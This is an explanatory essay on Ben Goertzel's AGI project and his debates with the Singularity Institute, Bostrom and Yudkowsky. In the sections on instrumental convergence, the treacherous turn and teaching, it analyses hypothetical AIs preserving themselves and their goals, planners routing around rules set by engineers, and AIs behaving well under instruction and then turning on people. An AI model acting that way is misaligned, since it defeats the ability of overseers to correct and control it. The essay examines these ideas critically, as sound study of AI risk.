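A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Goertzel and his co-authors predicted in 2023 that human-level AGI "will defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures". They gave as examples current LLMs "or anything centered on these", so the prediction also covers systems that surround a language model with tools.

The team argued that LLMs generalize only slightly beyond their training data. This is enough for many tasks, because the data cover most of what people ask about. But the team thought this limit made LLMs weak at original work and systematic multi-step reasoning. One of their examples was "producing groundbreaking mathematical theorems".

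They did want LLMs as components. A Hyperon system could send an LLM a question in ordinary language and turn the reply into atoms. Potapov suggested treating LLMs as something like reflexes or skills, controlled by explicit knowledge and a reasoning engine.

In January 2023, Goertzel rated ChatGPT's contribution to human-level AGI as "perhaps just a teensy bit", and in October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1 model a big step, "But Not Exactly Towards AGI". In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he described an LLM as an "amazing knowledge oracle" for the system's main cognitive loop to consult. He placed himself between Yann LeCun, who considers LLMs an off-ramp on the way to AGI, and those who expect to reach AGI by making LLMs larger.

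His best argument in the interview is that LLMs, unlike brains, don't keep learning as they work. A company trains an LLM, freezes it and sells access to it. If engineers simply continue training a network on new material, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies get around this by storing notes outside the model, which Goertzel considers good for selling products but not a route to AGI.

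His team is working on predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation, the standard training method. Backpropagation sends an error signal back through the entire network, while predictive coding has each part adjust itself mostly from nearby errors. Goertzel expects this to suit continual learning better and to run on networks of ordinary computers. For comparison, Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports Huang's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If predictive coding worked at scale, Hyperon would have a real cost advantage, but the team has not yet shown that it does.

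### GPT-6 Astra

Later results have weakened the 2023 argument about mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society fairly points out that the proof doesn't count towards Astra's own abilities because a different model produced it, but this makes no difference to the argument about language models in general.

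Goertzel could reply, as he told Shapira, that the best systems for mathematics and programming are no longer pure LLMs, since engineers combine them with code interpreters and proof checkers. He cited the accidental release of some 600,000 lines of code from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which he called "neural-symbolic hackery". This software does matter, but in these systems the language model proposes the steps and the other tools check them, which is the kind of LLM-centred design that he and his co-authors had ruled out.

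The results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments, are harder to interpret. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It also kept compact symbolic notes on the current level, the position of objects and what each control did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

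Goertzel could claim some of that vindication, since Hyperon is also based on the idea that a mind needs explicit symbols. But Astra wrote its own symbols, without an AtomSpace or a separate logic engine to control it. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how Astra works or how robust this ability is, so Astra may contain more than a conventional language model.

The evidence on memory is similarly mixed. Astra came close to a perfect score only when the test software preserved its reasoning between requests. This supports Goertzel's view that memory is a serious weakness of LLMs, but it also shows that a fairly simple addition can repair much of that weakness, at least within a single task.

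In its September 2026 assessment, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Turing. It found evidence of ability in several areas the tests cover, but nobody had tested Astra directly in others. The older proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do ordinary human jobs. A more recent one, by Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets ten very different tasks and treats success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

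Astra scored lower on practical work than in mathematics. It reached 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

The assessment is careful and gives Astra credit for its results, even though Goertzel chairs the society and leads a rival project. It does not refute the broadest form of the 2023 prediction, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and still be poor at learning a job over several months. But the prediction now depends much more on long-term learning, physical skills and open-ended work than on mathematics.

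The society published the assessment in its own name, and Goertzel's main statements of 2026 came before Astra. In the spring, he wrote that returns from larger models had flattened, with ten times the training compute giving roughly twice the improvement on benchmarks he did not name. He added that the gains were not the kind of generalization that AGI researchers care about. A few months later, Astra did well on a test designed to measure how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar settings, which seems to weaken that claim.

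Hyperon has not faced a comparable public test, as far as the project's announcements show. Neither the alpha announcement nor Goertzel's spring essay gives a score for it on any general benchmark. In his other 2026 essay, Goertzel wrote that his team was "not far from" systems that would beat the big companies' LLMs in key practical ways. A strong Hyperon score on ARC-AGI-3 would be good evidence for that claim.

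### Goertzel's forecasts

Around 2007, Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". AGI had not arrived ten years later. When Shapira brought this up in 2026, Goertzel answered that the human species "certainly didn't" try. In his view, the people who controlled the money took AGI seriously only after ChatGPT impressed them.

Shapira conceded the point, and it is partly fair, because the roughly $50 million Goertzel's projects raised is tiny by the standards of today's AI companies. But a forecast with this condition is very hard to prove wrong. The title of the talks doesn't specify how much effort would be enough, so the forecaster can always say afterwards that there was too little.

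When large sums eventually arrived, they went mostly into language models. The success of those models suggests that money speeds up AI research, but it can't show that OpenCog would have reached AGI by 2017 with a similar budget. Classic's developers later found it too slow and too awkward to build on. More money might have exposed these problems sooner, but the developers would still have had to solve them.

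In the 2026 interview, Goertzel put human-level AGI at about 2029, with 2027 and 2032 also plausible. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted 2029 in a 2005 book, and Goertzel says he agreed with that date at the time. If so, in the 2000s he expected AGI in about 2017 with an extraordinary effort and in 2029 without one.

He is bolder in his spring essay, where he gives 12 to 18 months as the earliest likely time for AGI, which would be in 2027, but adds that it "could easily be 36-48 months instead". The essay also appeals for staff and investors for OpenBGI, a new organization meant to develop and deploy Hyperon, so he had a reason to stress the early date. He writes that he believes he knows how to build a human-level AGI, and he told Shapira that he expects to do it before the large companies.

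None of the 2026 dates has passed. If Astra or a close successor qualifies as AGI, Goertzel's 2029 date will have been a good forecast, though he expected a different kind of system. If AGI needs something that language models can't provide, Hyperon still has to go from an alpha release to AGI by about 2030 to meet even his slower estimate.

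## The dispute with the Singularity Institute over AI risk

Goertzel wants his forecasts about AGI to come true, but several people at the Singularity Institute, which had helped pay for OpenCog, thought his success would probably end humanity.

The disagreement is older than OpenCog. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, visited Webmind in New York in 2000 and tried to persuade the company to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about making it safe. He also showed Goertzel a programming language, Flare, that he was developing to build AGI himself.

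The dispute became public in October 2010. Readers influenced by the Institute had filled the comments on Goertzel's blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. He replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defines the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety is highly likely to lead to "an involuntary end for the human race". The Institute called an AI designed to stay reliably good for humans "Friendly AI".

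Goertzel conceded that AGI carries significant risks and could wipe out humanity, but he objected to calling this outcome "highly likely". The dispute is therefore mainly about its probability.

### The four premises

Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put together one with four premises, based on things the Institute's supporters often told him.

The first argument is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel found this plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. His main answer is that nobody plans to build a random mind. He made this point to Anna Salamon of the Institute when she spoke to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. He proposed to build a roughly human-like mind with friendly-looking goals and raise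 it with care. By his account, Salamon then retreated to the weaker claim that any risk of extinction calls for great caution.

Goertzel is right that a designed mind does not have the same odds of being friendly as a random one. But if friendly minds are rare, developers have little room for error, which is still a reason to ask how reliably they can design one.

The second premise is that human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI that starts with roughly human values could soon end up with no respect for human values. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. This doesn't seem to address the worry, because those changes happened among people who shared the same basic needs and emotions, and an AGI might not share them.

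The third is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely. In a hard takeoff, an AGI improves its own design, uses its greater intelligence to improve it again, and becomes vastly superhuman before anyone can stop it. Goertzel thought this was possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. His whole approach depends on that gradual progress, because researchers can learn from early systems only if they have time to study them.

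The fourth is that a hard takeoff from an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would very probably be fatal. Goertzel was unsure how probable this was, and expected experiments with early AGIs to show what the probability depends on. His answer is honest but uncomfortable, since he was trying to build such a system. He would reply that people would also die because of delay, since AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. His answer to anyone who held back beneficial AGI over speculative fears was "you're killing my grandma".

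Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. A proof about a program assumes that the hardware and the laws of physics behave as expected, and nobody knows how to turn "friendly to humans" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. GOLEM, his theoretical design for a self-modifying AI that might keep its original goals, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

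These are good objections to the Institute's remedy, but they don't make AGI safer. If nobody can prove that an AGI is safe, people who fear it have more reason to oppose building one.

### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

In early 2012 Goertzel debated these questions in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director. They published the exchange as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) and *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012).

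Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser agreed that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

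Goertzel and Muehlhauser both defined intelligence roughly as skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. By this definition, a superintelligence could have the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel considered this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only when judged by Goertzel's own goals. He thought the machine was unlikely to decide to change its goal, since it would then make fewer Mickey Mouse images.

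Muehlhauser's view was a specific case of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it could ultimately want. Goertzel was willing to grant this "in principle" but thought it beside the point. His own "interdependency thesis" held that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice, so some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence.

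Goertzel argued partly that working out every action from an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would also rely on habits and other implicit processes, which could pull it away from its original goal. Bostrom had suggested that a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. Goertzel thought the pi-calculating machine would probably drift towards something "less idiotic". A reader commented below the dialogue that people already spend their lives on pi, proving theorems about it and building special computers to calculate it.

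The two theses are compatible, since one concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and the other which are likely. The Institute could accept that intelligence and goals are linked and still ask whether the link favours humans. Drift is also a problem for Goertzel's own plan, because a mind that can drift away from a goal like Mickey Mouse could also become less kind. He needs the drift to go in a good direction, and in 2012 he had no rigorous argument that it would.

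Muehlhauser tried to avoid the word "intelligence" by talking about "optimization power", the ability to make the world match one's preferences. He argued that human wishes are complex and people are confused about them, so a superhuman optimizer would almost certainly pursue something else. Goertzel doubted that "optimizing" would be a useful description of such a mind. He said a dog might similarly regard a human as an "eating and mating power". The comparison is a good warning against confident predictions, but being unable to understand a superhuman mind gives people no reason to expect good treatment from it.

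They also disagreed about instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals intact and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Goertzel accepted that such aims are widely useful but denied that this made the AGIs people build likely to adopt them, because "a wide range" of goals may fall far short of nearly all goals. He also thought the argument assumed that something like natural selection would produce the AGIs, when engineers might design them carefully.

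In his strongest reply of the dialogue, Muehlhauser argued that a system counts as intelligent because it makes plans, and that a good planner will find the steps that help it reach its goals, whether or not it evolved. If engineers add a rule against one of those steps, a superhuman planner has a reason to find a way around it. Goertzel could still hope to build a mind that pursues its goals less single-mindedly, and he is right that "a wide range" doesn't specify a probability. But Muehlhauser's argument doesn't depend on natural selection, so even careful engineers would have to deal with the problem.

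Goertzel concluded that both sides had intuitions stronger than their arguments. The Institute's arguments, he said, supported the claim that superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone", but its people believed something much stronger. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if raised properly, but he could argue only that this was plausible.

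He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This fairly describes how democracies work, but it is a much weaker rule for deciding what to build, because a project that might kill everyone imposes its risk on people who never agreed to it.

### Raising an AGI well

Goertzel proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' assistants, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to go further or pause.

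Goertzel set out the details in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), written with Joel Pitt, one of the two OpenCog developers the Institute had funded. They aim to make a friendly outcome significantly more likely than not, but do not guarantee one. They also say that nobody can estimate how much their methods would help.

Two of the nine methods concern the design of the mind. One is to make an AGI able to learn ethics in several forms, including remembered cases, reasoning, habit and a sense of other people's feelings. The other is to give it a stable hierarchy of explicit goals, because people often drop their goals and can abuse power. The OpenCog characters of the time fell far short of this. Their built-in demands included energy, certainty and company, and the developers had not chosen the social demands specifically to promote friendliness.

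Three methods concern what the AGI learns and from whom. Human teachers would correct the AGI and explain why, starting with simple lessons such as sharing and progressing to abstract justice. The AGI would also learn from large numbers of people over the internet. Better online discussion would help people with opposing views find values they could share. Goertzel had earlier proposed Coherent Aggregated Volition, a compact and consistent set of values close to those humanity holds collectively. It was a simpler alternative to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

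Another two rely on supervision. Early self-improvement should be slow and closely involve humans, and a community of AGIs should correct any member that goes wrong. Goertzel and Pitt admit that the community would offer no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky had also wanted a way to slow self-improvement, and his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes a "controlled ascent", in which the AI delays its takeoff while the programmers catch up.

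The last two recommendations are that ethical theory should advance alongside the software and that serious AGI work should start soon, because the same ideas would progress more slowly on 2012 computers than on later ones. This was a reasonable argument for starting early, but OpenCog did not get far before much faster hardware arrived, so the argument gives little reason to hurry now.

Teaching is central to the plan and is also its weakest part. A pupil can learn what its teachers want to hear without coming to care about it, and an AGI with other goals would have a good reason to behave well while being taught. In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, Cox (2015) raises the separate difficulty that mainstream ethical theories are poorly suited to building and educating an AGI.

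As a more drastic fallback, Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AGI of at least human intelligence with the power to watch and police the world. It would stop anyone from building superhuman AGI too early, then give up control once people understood how to build it safely. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that building a Nanny would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically modified itself, which is one of the main unsolved problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel replied that a Nanny wouldn't need to modify itself radically, but Muehlhauser expected any advanced AI to try to improve itself because this would help it achieve its goals. Even if Goertzel is right about self-modification, people would have to trust the Nanny with enormous power before they had the safety theory it was meant to give them time to develop.

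### Openness and misuse

In 2010 Goertzel said he worried much more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. That worry makes publishing OpenCog's code harder to defend, since anyone can copy it and remove the safeguards.

Goertzel and Pitt say they can't argue rigorously for openness. They believe that more people reading the code will find more of its faults, and they distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. A secret project can also lose control of its work if a member defects or an outsider seizes it. Goertzel and Pitt also point out that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous technical knowledge that is already public, mainly because their members tend to lack the skills to turn it into working technology.

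That last point is the weakest, because a capable AGI could supply the missing skills. Openness also works less well for AGI than for ordinary software. When volunteers find a fault in a web browser, its developers can release a fix, but nobody can make a hostile group install a fix for its AGI.

The case against secrecy is better. A company or government that controlled the first powerful AGI could abuse it, and outsiders might not know until it was too late. Openness reduces this danger by giving more people access, but that also makes it more likely that someone will misuse the technology. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge this trade-off and say that nobody can yet weigh it rigorously.

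### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky's book

In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom among the thinkers who knew the Scary Idea and didn't accept it. Goertzel later reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in an article with the same main title (Goertzel, 2015). He described the book as a more rigorous version of the Scary Idea but said its arguments were no stronger than the Institute's.

Goertzel complains that Bostrom's careful wording suggests more than it establishes. For example, "a wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 1%. In one chapter Bostrom asks whether doom is the default outcome, but Goertzel thinks the chapter shows only that doom is possible. He also thinks many of the dangers Bostrom describes come from building AIs to maximize rewards and may not apply to other designs.

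Goertzel also makes his largest concession in the review. He tends to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals, if left free to modify itself, will probably stop pursuing those goals eventually, and he partly agrees that it will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He disagrees with Bostrom mainly about whether this would quite likely end the human race, and suggests that very advanced AGIs might go somewhere else and leave people alone.

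This puts him much closer to the Institute than the tone of the debate implies. It also weakens the case for raising an AGI well, because the effects of a good upbringing may not last. He could reply that the upbringing would still influence which new goals the AGI adopts, but this is again an intuition.

Goertzel also offers a new argument against instrumental convergence. He writes that if AGIs compete, the winners may be those willing to create successors quite unlike themselves, because an AGI that insists on preserving its identity and goals would have fewer options. This is a clever objection to the idea that every AGI will protect itself, but a contest that favours systems concerned only with making powerful successors doesn't sound any safer for humans.

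Goertzel's most useful suggestion was to test for what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely. He proposed experiments with AIs below the human level to find out when it happens and whether an AI's relationship with its creators makes a difference.

The idea of stopping AI development reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That October, *OpenCog Hyperon* gave Goertzel's view that a pause was not plausible, because AI brings obvious short-term benefits and any country that slowed down would fall behind. He and Pitt had made much the same argument in 2012,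 adding that governments would struggle to define AGI in law or detect a secret project. No general pause followed the letter, though Goertzel's forecast that countries won't stop doesn't settle whether they should.

The 2023 paper also reports that language models predict ethical judgments very well, and are better than most people at predicting what a highly ethical person would do. Goertzel suggests that a Hyperon system could consult one before acting, with PLN checking the answers in case someone has manipulated the model. The finding weakens the claim that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn, but it doesn't show that a machine would act on them. Goertzel himself says that people's main ethical problem is putting their own interests ahead of what they know is right.

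In 2024 Goertzel started a conference series on steering AGI in a good direction, beginning with the Beneficial AGI Summit. The next year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel responded with the essay that recalls the Webmind visit. By then he was arguing that decentralized AGI is "technically safer" as well as fairer. He writes that if thousands or millions of people help govern an AGI, it is less likely to have the narrow and destructive goals that the doom scenarios assume.

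Decentralization could well make it harder for one company to impose its aims on everyone else. But it offers much less protection against an AGI that fails to learn the goals its makers intended, because even people who agree on good values may not know how to give them to a machine.

Goertzel also claims that language models count against orthogonality, because training can influence their values. This seems backwards, because if developers can train the same kind of model towards different values, its intelligence doesn't fix its goals. His other example is that mammals are generally both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. But humans, the most intelligent mammals, exploit other species on an enormous scale.

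Goertzel accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a review that is also very critical of their book, the two claim only that superintelligence built with current techniques would almost certainly lead to extinction. Goertzel could therefore accept much of their case against today's neural networks and still defend Hyperon, if he can show that its design avoids the same problems.

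Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make Goertzel's old complaint again in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that people worried about AI still have no standard argument for critics to answer, and that the new book comes closest but lacks evidence. All three work for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they also have a stake in the matter.
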